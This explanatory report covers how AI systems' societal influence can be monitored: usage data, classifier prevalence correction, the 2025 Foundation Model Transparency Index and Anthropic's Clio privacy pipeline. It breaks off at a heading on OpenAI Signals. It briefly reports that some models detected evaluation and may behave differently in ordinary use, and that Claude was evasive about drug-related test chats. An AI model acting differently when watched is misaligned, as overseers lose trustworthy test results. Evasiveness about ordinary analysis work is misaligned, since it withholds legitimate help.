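# Transparency and Monitoring of AI Systems' Influence on Society

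## What must be visible before AI's influence can be monitored

The societal influence of AI systems is the changes they cause in institutions and in what people across a population believe, decide or do. Monitoring that influence means measuring it repeatedly, so that governments, researchers and the public can notice a change in time to respond. More than a billion people now use AI systems, many of them through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The company that runs a chatbot, its provider, stores users' conversations and account details. These usage data (records of who uses a system, for what and how) are the richest evidence of how chatbots affect people, but hardly anyone outside the provider can see them.

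Most of the popular chatbots run on proprietary models, whose providers keep the weights (the numbers set by training), training data and usage records private. Developers commonly test their models before release, but what happens afterwards is less well covered. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They concluded that the methods for monitoring systems in real use, and even the vocabulary, are still at an early stage. Nicholas (2024), in *Grounding AI Policy*, described the consequence for lawmakers. Researchers had shown that chatbots could mislead voters, give unsound medical advice or discriminate between job applicants, but lawmakers could not find out which of these things were happening, or how often.

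### Capability, use, output and influence

Writing about AI's impact often conflates capability (what a model can do in a test), use (what people do with it), output (what it tells them) and influence (what changes in people or institutions as a result). Suppose that during an election, a provider knows that its model can write a persuasive leaflet, that 2% of conversations concern the vote, and that its chatbot describes one candidate more warmly than the other. The provider then has findings on capability, use and output, but may still have no idea how many people voted differently because of the chatbot.

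We cannot safely infer how people use a model from what it can do. A high score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, shows that a model can do mathematics but not that people use it for mathematics. In *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use*, Balayn, Rao and colleagues (2026) examined 111 public documents from the major developers and found more about potential uses than actual ones. Few of the documents covered where or when people use the systems, and many described their methods in too little detail for readers to judge their claims.

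Another reason output is a poor guide to influence is that people may ignore a slanted answer or may have already agreed with it. An accurate, even-handed answer can still have a large effect, for instance if people who get their news from a chatbot stop paying for the local newspaper that gathered it.

Influence is a matter of cause and effect, so measuring it takes a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose heavy chatbot users turn out to be lonelier than other people. The chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have turned to the chatbot. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) builds the comparison into a definition of an AI system's usefulness to a person:

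utility = C(after) − C(before)

C is a list of measurements of what the person can do, such as the quality of their decisions or how much they retain. The same subtraction works for beliefs and habits, and the main difficulty is choosing what to subtract. Suppose a student scores 60 on an essay test before she has a chatbot, and a month later scores 75 with its help and 55 without. The chatbot adds 20 points to her unaided score that day, but her unaided score is 5 points lower than it was a month earlier. If similar classmates without a chatbot rose from 60 to 65 over the month, her loss is closer to 10 points, and estimating it requires their results as well as hers.

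A randomised experiment provides a comparison group. Researchers assign people to conditions by chance, so they can attribute a difference in outcomes to the condition. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, want the field to treat a chatbot as an intervention and measure its effects on people, whereas many studies have given psychological questionnaires to the model. One trial they review tracked the loneliness and social contacts of people who talked with a ChatGPT model over four weeks. They acknowledge that participants drop out, that volunteers differ from everyone else, and that people who know researchers are logging their chats may chat differently. Studies of manipulation also tend to cover a single session, while the changes that worry Mitchell and colleagues build up over months. Trials of individuals also cannot estimate effects that arise only once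 nearly everybody has a chatbot, because giving one to half of a few thousand volunteers leaves newspapers, schools and employers unchanged.

Monitors should also compare an AI system's effects with those of a realistic alternative. In 2024 testers found chatbots misstating election law and sending voters to the wrong polling places, and shortly afterwards Google stopped Gemini from answering questions about elections. Nicholas argues that nobody could tell whether this helped without knowing how many people relied on Gemini for election information, since the block might have spared them errors or cut them off from a useful source. The assessment criteria in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) include the same kind of baseline. Assessors ask for evidence that a system does better than the status quo, and for an account of how its wider social effects differ between groups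 and change over time.

### Four places to measure

Evidence can come from the provider's records, from the system's answers to test questions, from users themselves, and from public traces such as documents.

Provider records cover by far the most people. They contain the text of conversations, timestamps, refusals and signs of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a new answer, but they don't record what happens outside the chat. In an example from Nicholas, someone who asks for an email demanding an overdue payment may be running a scam or trying to get through an awkward exchange with an acquaintance, and the log is the same in both cases.

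Each company also has data on only its own part of AI use. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) traces which companies hold which data. OpenAI develops the model behind ChatGPT, hosts it and runs the application, so it has all the data. When people used GPT-4 through the language-learning app Duolingo Max, the app's developer received their data, and the host that processed the requests was expected to respect their privacy. When someone downloads an open model and runs it on a home computer, no company has a record of that use. A count of business subscriptions would also miss much of the use of AI for work. In the survey behind Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*, 36% of people who had used AI in the past week had used it for work, yet only about 18% said their job gave them access to a chatbot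 (another 18% were unsure).

Anyone with black-box access, which means being able only to send a system inputs and see its outputs, can put test questions to it. Longitudinal monitoring, which means asking the same questions at regular intervals and keeping the answers, can reveal unannounced changes in a chatbot's behaviour. Testers have to repeat each question because the answers can vary. A harder problem is that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which leads Rao and colleagues to note the suspicion that these models behave differently in ordinary use. Test questions also don't show who asks a chatbot such things, how they word their questions, what earlier conversations they had, or what happens as a result.

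Users know things that logs don't contain, such as what they believed beforehand, what they did next and which other chatbots they consult. Surveys and experiments can collect this information, and some users will also share their chat histories. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific requested their ChatGPT data under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and donated it to the study.

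*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses several public collections of real conversations, but gives no estimate of how often AI users in general discuss politics because none of the collections is a random sample. The largest, WildChat, comes from people who found a public chat service and agreed to the release of their conversations. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), it has 1,039,785 transcripts, all from between April 2023 and 1 May 2024, so it doesn't cover models released since. A more recent effort, the AI Observatory, pools seven existing datasets. The journalist Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that it has 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 users and 52 models, from 2023 to 2025. A problem that arose in one conversation in 1,000 would appear about 25 times in a collection of that size.

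Public traces are what AI use leaves in the open: turns of phrase in official documents, watermarks, incident reports, perhaps a movement in employment figures. Anyone can collect them without a company's permission, and they come closest to showing AI's influence on institutions. But they reveal only use that ends in something public, and an AI-written paragraph in a ministry's report is not evidence that the ministry decided anything differently. Incident databases have a similar gap. Participants in workshops run by Rao and colleagues complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Harm spread thinly over thousands of people may not be noticeable in any one of them, in which case there is no incident to report.

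Measurement of this kind after a system's release is called post-deployment monitoring. Rao and colleagues distinguish monitoring an AI system, which is their subject, from monitoring the AI "ecosystem", which includes adoption, economic trends and indicators of how society is doing. Large-scale impact is one of their six categories of system monitoring, but they found that the field lacks agreed measures of benefit to people. Much of what counts as societal influence therefore falls under ecosystem monitoring.

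Stein and colleagues propose linking information on which industries build a model into their products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. Their precedent is the US Food and Drug Administration, which considers a drug's population-level effects alongside the observations of individual doctors, and can require a new warning or take the drug off the market. The precedent is encouraging, but drugs are easier to monitor than chatbots. A prescription records the drug, the dose and the patient, and doctors have some idea which symptoms to look for. Chatbots have no standard dose, and people don't report changes in their opinions the way they report symptoms to a doctor.

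### Why private chats leave so little behind

Public social media posts are easier to study than chatbot conversations. A public post has an address and a date, and anyone who sees it can save it, dispute it or report it. If ten thousand people see the post, one archived copy documents what all of them read. A chatbot generates its answer for one person, sometimes using stored information from that person's earlier conversations. Nobody else sees the answer when it is given, so nobody else can dispute it then, and the only copies may be in the user's account and on the provider's servers.

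*Beyond Red Teaming*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP), describes the obstacles researchers face in capturing chats as they happen, even with the user's consent. A research team would have to build its own tool, such as a browser extension that copies the page. Copying chats from a phone is close to impossible, especially on an iPhone, so the data might miss a large part of people's use. Researchers also take on legal liability.

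Privacy is a real obstacle to monitoring, though it is also used as an excuse. In the survey reported in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents regarded chatbot data as sensitive or highly sensitive. People have most reason to keep private the conversations most likely to matter for a study of influence, such as those about illness, marriage or despair. One such conversation may reveal little. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a pattern of depressive thoughts over many sessions gives a much fuller picture of the risk than a single mention. Finding such a pattern requires linking one person's conversations across months, which creates the kind of record that privacy rules exist to protect.

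Social media platforms once gave academics broad access to data through programming interfaces but withdrew it as web data became more valuable, according to the Open Data Institute (ODI). The EU then wrote researcher access into law with its Digital Services Act. AI companies had given outsiders less access to begin with. In 2024, Nicholas found that they let outsiders probe their products for flaws but offered no access to information on how people used those products.

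### Disclosure to whom

"Transparency" can mean a blog post for everyone or a confidential file for one official. The audience determines which questions the data can settle.

| Audience | What it typically gets | Questions it can answer | What it still cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Summary reports and percentages | What does the provider measure? Is the reported figure rising? | Whether the figure is right |
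| Approved researchers | Non-public data, on conditions | Is the estimate sound? Which groups does it concern? Does heavier use go with a change in people's lives? | Anything beyond the approved request |
| Auditors | Confidential access to a system or to internal documents | Did the provider measure what it claims to have measured? Do its safeguards work as described? | Effects on people that the provider never studied |
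| Regulators | Reports and records that the law lets them demand | Do several providers have the same problem? Has one broken the law? | Anything that no company has recorded |

Public reports carry little privacy risk, but Nicholas warns that their methods can be opaque and that companies can use them to serve their own interests. Outsiders can score companies on how much they disclose, but they need access to other evidence to check whether the disclosures are true. Speaking to Guo about companies' usage reports, Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who co-leads the AI Observatory, said, "There is no independent source to corroborate it."

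Approved researchers can examine the data behind a published figure. Under the Digital Services Act, authorities can approve "vetted researchers" to request a large platform's non-public data. With the consent of the people concerned, researchers could also link usage records to surveys to connect what people asked a chatbot with what later happened to them. Of the routes that Nicholas compares, direct access to chat logs has the most serious privacy problems, and he doubts that technical protections will always be enough to justify it. Auditors work under confidentiality and check the provider's own claims, with access that ranges from the chat window to the inside of the company.

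Regulators have the advantage of being able to compel disclosure and compare companies. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, suggest that regulators could learn which sectors and regions depend on which models, and so notice when too much depends on a single supplier. They point to Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives anonymised payment data from card companies. Providers object that a breakdown by sector would show competitors where the market gaps are. That is a fair argument against publishing the breakdown but a much weaker one against giving it to a regulator in confidence, although Stein and colleagues caution that full confidentiality has in the past set commercial interests against public safety. Stein and Dunlop also say that government scanning of people's chats limits political freedom, which is a good reason for regulators to ask for totals rather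 than the text of conversations. But regulators who receive only totals have to trust the software that counts the millions of conversations.

### From flagged conversations to a true share

The usual figure in such a report is a prevalence: the share of conversations, or of users, in which something occurs. To estimate it, a provider runs a classifier, a program (often itself a language model) that sorts conversations into categories, and counts how many it flags. The flagged share is not yet the prevalence, because classifiers make two kinds of mistake. The detection rate is the fraction of real cases that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the fraction of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. Flags come from both groups:

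flagged share = detection rate × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction, which goes back to Rogan and Gladen in 1978. It fails if the two rates are equal, because the classifier then flags real cases and harmless conversations equally often, so its flags don't help tell the two apart.

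False positives can greatly inflate a classifier's estimate of how common a harm is. In an invented example, 1,000 out of a million conversations involve some harm, a true share of 0.1%. The classifier detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it flags 900 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones. The flagged share is about 1.09%, nearly eleven times the true share, and only about 8% of the flags are correct.

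With exact error rates the formula recovers the 0.1%. In practice people estimate those rates by checking a sample by hand. Suppose they check 10,000 harmless conversations. On average the classifier will have flagged 100 of them, but chance alone will often move that number by ten in either direction. If it comes out at 90, the checkers put the false-positive rate at 0.9%, and the estimate doubles:

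(1.089% − 0.9%) / (90% − 0.9%) ≈ 0.21%

If it comes out at 110, the estimate falls below zero. An error in the detection rate changes the estimate far less. Assuming a rate of 80% when the true rate is 90% raises the estimate only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

Social media companies have met this problem in daily operation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. For rare violations, the company watches the false-positive rate at least as closely as the detection rate, and it applies the correction once false positives reach roughly a tenth of the measured level; in the invented example, they exceed nine tenths. Pinterest also measures error rates on a sample drawn the same way as the main one, because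 a classifier may do worse on risky material than on a convenient set of test cases. When the measured prevalence jumps, the company suspects the classifier first and has experts review the most influential flags before accepting the rise as real.

A classifier can also miss defects that exist. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check on AI agents that handle transactions. The check caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect, so when it reported none in one set of conversations, that result gave almost no information about the true number. A company that reports finding very few cases of a problem should also report what share of actual cases its method would detect.

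Prevalence also depends on whether the provider counts conversations or users. If everyone has 100 conversations a year and one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the harm may affect 0.1% of users in every conversation they have, or as many as 10% of users once each. Anyone checking a published prevalence needs to know what the provider counted, the raw flagged share, both error rates, and the size and origin of the hand-checked sample.

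Relative trends are a poor substitute for absolute levels. Pinterest keeps its absolute figures for sensitive policies confidential, and Dobi and colleagues report mostly relative changes. With the invented classifier, if the harm doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% of conversations, the flagged share would rise from 1.09% to 1.18%, and a chart of flags indexed to 100 would rise only to 108.

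## How much AI companies disclose: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Outsiders can check a provider's figures only if the provider publishes them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they publish about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs it with researchers from Berkeley, MIT and Princeton. Editions came out in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. The latest, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies and gave them an average of 40.7 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024.

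### How a company earns a point

The index has 100 indicators, each scored zero or one. Thirty-four cover the resources used to build a model, such as training data, computing power and labour. Thirty cover the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release. The other 36, called "downstream" indicators, cover who uses the model, under what rules, and what the company does when something goes wrong. For each indicator, the team wrote a question, a criterion and an example of an answer that would earn the point.

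In 2025 the team asked 23 companies to submit a report covering all 100 indicators, and seven did. The team wrote the reports for another six, including Anthropic and xAI, from official sources such as company websites and technical documents. An AI agent built on Claude searched the same sources in parallel. On average, it found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed information that people had found on eight. Most of the extra information was on downstream indicators. The team checked everything the agent found.

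Two team members then scored each indicator independently. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Each company saw its draft scores and could correct or add to them, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

The criteria can be strict. One indicator requires a company to list all the methods it uses to process training data. Anthropic's documentation mentions several, "including deduplication and classification", but Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gave it no point, partly because "including" leaves open whether there are others. Another indicator covers the main sources of usage data that a company trains on. Anthropic had disclosed that it trains on data from Claude users who opt in, but the scorers withheld the point because they could not tell which products this covered. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, IBM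 earned the point by stating that it does not train its Granite models on prompts from watsonx, its AI platform for businesses.

### The indicators on use and its consequences

Nineteen of the downstream indicators bear most directly on societal influence. The team sorts them into three groups.

| Group | Indicator | What a company must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Usage data | Distribution channels with usage data | The channels that give it data on the model's use |
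| | Amount of usage | How much people use the model |
| | Classification of usage data | A representative, anonymised dataset that sorts queries into categories |
| | Data retention and deletion policy | How long it keeps users' data and how it deletes them |
| | Geographic statistics | How use varies by place |
| Impact | Internal products and services | Its own top five products that use the model |
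| | External products and services | The top five products from other companies that use the model |
| | Users of internal products | Monthly active users of each of its own top five |
| | Consumer/enterprise usage | The split between consumers and businesses |
| | Enterprise users | The top five business customers |
| | Government use | The five largest government contracts |
| | Benefits assessment | An assessment of the benefits of deploying the model |
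| Monitoring | AI bug bounty | A public scheme that rewards people for finding flaws in the model |
| | Responsible disclosure policy | A process by which outsiders can report flaws |
| | Safe harbor | Its policy on legal action against researchers who test in good faith |
| | Security incident reporting | Major security incidents involving the model |
| | Misuse incident reporting | Misuse incidents involving the model |
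| | Coordination with government | Whether it coordinates evaluations with government bodies after release |
| | Feedback mechanisms | A way to send feedback, and a summary of the main kinds received |

The 13 companies together earned 16 of the 65 available points for usage data (25%), 26 of 91 for impact (29%) and 39 of 91 for monitoring (43%). IBM and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, account for 34 of these 81 points, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI earned none.

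Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, earned no points on the four indicators about how people use their models. OpenAI's only point for usage data was for its retention and deletion policy. Anthropic earned three of the five usage points. It missed the retention point because it didn't make clear how a user's deletion request affects the training data of current and future models. At most five companies earned that point. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI, among others, don't explain whether the company will remove a user's data from its training set on request.

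The highest scores for usage data are partly misleading. Writer earned all five points, although no company published detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. The likely explanation is a rule introduced in 2025 that lets a company earn a point by disclosing that it lacks the information and naming whoever has it. Writer and IBM sell models to businesses that build them into their own products, and both disclosed that they lack key information about this use. The rule is reasonable because it helps to know who holds the records, but a point earned this way gives the public no usage data. Without Writer and IBM, the average score for usage data falls from 25% to 13%.

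The impact indicators mostly cover a model's customers and products. Only one concerns effects on people, and it covers benefits. The monitoring group includes security and misuse incidents, but a company could earn all 19 points without publishing how common any harm is among its users. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, OpenAI received no credit for disclosing much more than Anthropic about effects on users' mental health after release.

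### The 2025 scores

The table shows each company's total in both years and its points in the three groups.

| Company | 2024 total | 2025 total | Usage data (of 5) | Impact (of 7) | Monitoring (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
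| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| xAI | – | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

IBM's 95 is the highest score in any edition. Because only 13 companies were scored, it also distorts some comparisons between groups. Companies headquartered in the United States average 43 points and the others 35.5, but without IBM the American average is 36.5. The US-based team also warns that its English-language searches may have missed disclosures by foreign companies, although a Chinese speaker ran extra searches for Alibaba and DeepSeek.

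Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, average 50 points, compared with 35 for other developers. IBM and AI21 Labs account for the gap, since the other three open-weight developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) average about 30. Publishing weights lets outsiders run a model, but it doesn't show them who else is running it or why.

The difference by business model is larger and remains when IBM is excluded. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses average 68, or 59 without IBM. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers average 30, and the two that serve mainly consumers, Meta and Midjourney, average 22.5. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building on a model takes on some of its risks, and so asks questions that ordinary users don't. Interviews in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) similarly found that developers often gave low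 priority to disclosures about social impact unless these helped them win customers or comply with regulation. This is a problem for monitoring influence on the public, because the companies with the largest stores of consumer conversations have the weakest commercial reasons to publish anything about them.

Companies gave several reasons for withholding information. Anthropic used the same sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 indicators. Google gave more specific reasons, saying, for example, that figures on computing power could help competitors reverse-engineer its models. For some questions about downstream impact, it said the impact was difficult to measure. Trade secrecy is a much more plausible reason for withholding the details of a training run than for withholding the number of misuse incidents.

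### How much of the fall is real

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the university's announcement of the results, put the fall in its headline. But the two averages cover different companies. Five of the 14 companies scored in 2024 were absent in 2025, and four newcomers took their place. The nine companies in both editions averaged 55.3 in 2024 and 49.2 in 2025, so the fall breaks down as follows:

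five companies leave: 58 → 55.3 (−2.7)

the same nine, a year later: 55.3 → 49.2 (−6.1)

four companies join: 49.2 → 40.7 (−8.5)

About two-thirds of the 17-point fall therefore comes from the change in companies. The newcomers averaged only 21.5.

The remaining six points could reflect changes in what companies disclosed, in what the team asked, or both. Of the 100 indicators, nine are unchanged from 2024, 36 are adapted and 55 are new. Some became harder to meet, such as one that used to accept a general description of a model's capabilities and now requires a list of those the company specifically trained for. Others became easier, because the team now asks for the top five data sources instead of all of them and gives points for some admitted gaps. These changes could have raised or lowered the average, and measuring their effect would require scoring the 2024 disclosures against the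 2025 criteria.

Who writes the report also affects the score. Companies that submitted their own reports averaged 54, and those whose reports the team wrote averaged 25. Part of that gap arises because companies can disclose new information in their own reports. But the companies that submitted reports also did better on six indicators that depend on information that was already public, such as terms of use, averaging 4.6 points against 3.5. Anthropic and Mistral submitted their own reports in 2024, but the team wrote them in 2025. Mistral's flagship also changed from an open model to a closed one, which accounts for some of its 37-point drop.

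Comparing the same company's disclosures across years gives better evidence that some companies became more secretive. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power, and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data. Neither did so in 2025. OpenAI also disclosed less about how it monitors misuse. For the 2024 index, its documentation for GPT-4 described how human reviewers and classifiers detected misuse and how the company warned, suspended or banned users. The equivalent document for o3, the model scored in 2025, gave far less detail about enforcement. The share of contacted companies that submitted reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy.

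So transparency probably declined at most of these companies, but by much less than 17 points on average. The six companies in all three editions averaged 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025, which is still above their 2023 average, although the changes in method make this comparison rough.

The December 2025 edition is still the latest on the index's website. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a separate annual survey with a similar name, repeats the finding of a decline but adds no new scores. The 2025 scores apply to companies' flagship models as of May 2025, so they don't reflect disclosures about later models.

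### What a transparency score measures

A company earns a point for publishing a suitable statement, whether or not the statement is true. The team relies on companies' official communications and does not check them against internal records. It excludes media reports, partly because the company may not have confirmed them. This keeps the scoring consistent, but information found only in a newspaper investigation earns no point, even if it is accurate.

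Within a month of the first edition, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert published a critique titled *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023). Some features of the 2025 edition lend weight to his criticism. All indicators count equally, so publishing terms of use earns as much credit as publishing a representative sample of what people ask a chatbot. All 13 companies earned the point for terms of use, which also help a company defend itself in court. Companies also have a reason to tailor their disclosures to the scorers. Almost every IBM disclosure follows the format of the team's example answers, and IBM has since used its score to promote Granite. Stanford's centre has partnerships with IBM and Google, though Wan and colleagues state that these did not affect the scores. Readers can check the reasoning behind each score in the published reports.

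Wan and colleagues concede that earlier editions gave points for disclosures that weren't useful, and they raised the bar for several indicators in response. For example, a company now has to publish the code and prompts to get credit for a reproducible evaluation. Lambert was among the outside reviewers of the new indicators. Wan and colleagues also defend the index as a way to change what companies do. Eight of the 13 companies now disclose how they protect their model weights from theft. An earlier review of 16 companies that had promised the White House they would secure their weights found that 11 had published nothing about it. They credit the index with prompting some of the new disclosures.

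This answers the complaint about usefulness well, but it only partly answers the one about truth. A specific statement is easier to disprove than a vague one, but only if someone can get the evidence. Outsiders can check test results by rerunning the test, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published enough to allow this for capability evaluations, and only IBM did for risk evaluations. Checking usage data requires examining conversations that only the provider holds. Low scores are therefore easier to interpret than high ones. xAI, for example, scored zero on usage data after human researchers and an AI agent both looked for a disclosure and the company had a chance to point one out.

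### More about use, little about harm

A second review, the *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) by the non-profit Partnership on AI, assessed what 13 organisations publish about the effects of their models, using more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. Nine of the organisations are also in the Stanford index. The others are the Allen Institute for AI, Cohere, Microsoft and Stability AI (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). Partnership on AI rates the progress of "practice leaders" and of the rest of the field, without numerical scores, on four practices: sharing usage information, supporting research on societal impact, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback.

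The leaders made "significant" progress on usage information and "moderate" progress on the other three. The report's web page rates the other companies' progress on usage information as "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another. Those companies made limited progress on reporting incidents and violations.

Partnership on AI's good mark for usage information is compatible with usage data being the weakest downstream group in the Stanford index, because a few companies can publish much more while most still publish almost nothing. The index averages over all companies and measures how much they had disclosed by 2025, whereas Partnership on AI rates the leaders separately and measures improvement into 2026.

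Partnership on AI concludes that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are, or how AI affects society more broadly. Providers report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, but how common other kinds of misuse are remains unknown. When collecting feedback, providers prioritise security risks over broader safety concerns. They have warned of risks to entry-level workers, but have not published research on the abuse of workers or on how the industry sources its labour.

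Commercial incentives probably explain part of this pattern. Wan and colleagues note that capability results help to sell a model, while disclosing risks can invite lawsuits. The same is likely true of data from real conversations, since a chart of popular tasks is good publicity but an estimate of how many users a chatbot misled could be used as evidence in court. New rules may not change what the public can see. Partnership on AI finds that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct disclosures to private recipients. It also says that providers that host their own services can track how and why people use their models without compromising privacy. A provider that can count requests for coding help can also try to count conversations that went badly, although rare harms would require much closer attention to false positives.

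## How Anthropic and OpenAI publish usage data without publishing conversations

Anthropic and OpenAI both regularly publish statistics on how people use their chatbots but keep the conversations private. They have good reason to, because a transcript can reveal who wrote it even if it doesn't include their name. After Anthropic published transcripts of interviews with scientists and other workers, Li (2026) used AI agents to re-identify some of the scientists (*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*).

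Anthropic groups similar conversations and publishes a model-written description of each group. OpenAI sorts messages into fixed categories and publishes the share in each, after adding random noise. Descriptions can reveal uses that nobody thought to ask about, but it is much harder to prove that they protect users' privacy.

### One conversation's route through Clio

Anthropic's tool, Clio, turns a large sample of conversations into a browsable map of topics without anyone reading the conversations (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024).

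Marta Lind, an invented user, runs the only bakery in a village called Ostby and owes two months' rent. She tells Claude all of this and asks it to write a letter asking her landlord for more time. After four exchanges, she is happy with the draft.

Clio starts by extracting "facets", which are attributes of the conversation. A simple program counts the turns. A Claude model identifies the language and writes a short summary of the request, under instructions to leave out private information. For Marta's conversation, it might write that the user wants a letter asking a landlord for more time to pay the rent on business premises.

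Another model converts the summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that act as the coordinates of a point. Texts with similar meanings have points close together, so Marta's is near a request for a letter about a broken boiler and far from a request to debug a website. Clio groups the points with k-means, a standard algorithm. It picks k centres, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Analysts choose k, which can be many thousands for a large sample. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations form a continuum with few natural gaps, so a different k might group Marta with other small-business owners instead of other tenants.

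To protect privacy, Clio then discards any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts. If Marta's cluster had contained only six indebted bakers, no analyst would have seen it. For each remaining cluster, Claude reads a sample of the summaries and writes a description and a title, such as "Write letters to landlords about rent and repairs". It is again instructed to omit private details. Finally, a model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

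Thousands of clusters are too many to browse, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It groups them using k-means again, and Claude names the larger groups. Marta's cluster might sit under "Draft formal letters", within "Writing assistance". An analyst can open each level, see how many conversations it contains, and compare clusters by language or length. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, nearly all of it for extracting the facets.

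### How well Clio sorts and how well it hides

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether Clio finds the right topics by running it on chats whose topics they already knew. They chose 20 broad categories, then had Claude invent narrower topics within each and write 19,476 chats in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the chats, then matched each cluster to one of the 20 categories. It placed 94% of the chats correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing, and did about equally well in every language.

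These chats were probably easier to sort than real ones, since Claude wrote each of them to fit a category. But when reviewers checked real conversations by hand, they judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. The inaccurate summaries mostly came from long conversations on several topics.

Clio placed only 84% of chats correctly in a second artificial set, which covered subjects such as making illegal drugs and dangerous do-it-yourself medicine. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also made the test chats worse. Errors at either rate matter little for common topics but, as with any classifier, misplaced chats could outnumber the real cases of a rare harm.

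For the privacy test, a model scored text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). A score of 3, meaning the text might narrow the author down to a few thousand people, counted as acceptable. Marta's original request would score 1. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries scored 1 or 2. No cluster description scored below 4.

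That is a good result, but the last step scores clusters instead of the 5,000 individual conversations, so it covers fewer cases. Anthropic's cost estimate assumes 100 conversations per cluster. If that held here, the last step covered only about 50 cluster descriptions, and finding no private ones among 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The scorer was also a prompted model, like the layer that removes private clusters, so both could miss the same things. However, the scorer classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly.

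Tamkin and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of privacy. The best-known kind, differential privacy, requires a limit on how much any one person's data can change the published result. This limit is easy to set for a count, since removing Marta's conversation lowers the count by one, but much harder for a paragraph that a language model writes after reading dozens of summaries. One unusual summary might not affect the paragraph, or it might supply a whole clause. Without a guarantee, Anthropic can test Clio against known attacks but can't rule out new ones.

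In March 2026, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) presented the first privacy attack on systems of this type. It showed, on synthetic medical chats, that a user's information could leak through the layers of protection. In *Research highlight*, a post on his blog about privacy research, Ted recalls being "mildly surprised" that Anthropic had not used a provable definition of privacy. He had not criticised this at the time because the layers sounded reasonable and nobody had demonstrated a real risk.

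Anthropic has since let a team at Imperial College London try to identify users from a set of its real cluster descriptions. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the team had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, and could not identify anyone. It did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project, whose distinctive wording had survived into the description. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. The team's failure to identify anyone doesn't contradict Annamalai and colleagues' finding that the design can fail, because the team tested only one release.

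### How OpenAI Signals adds noise

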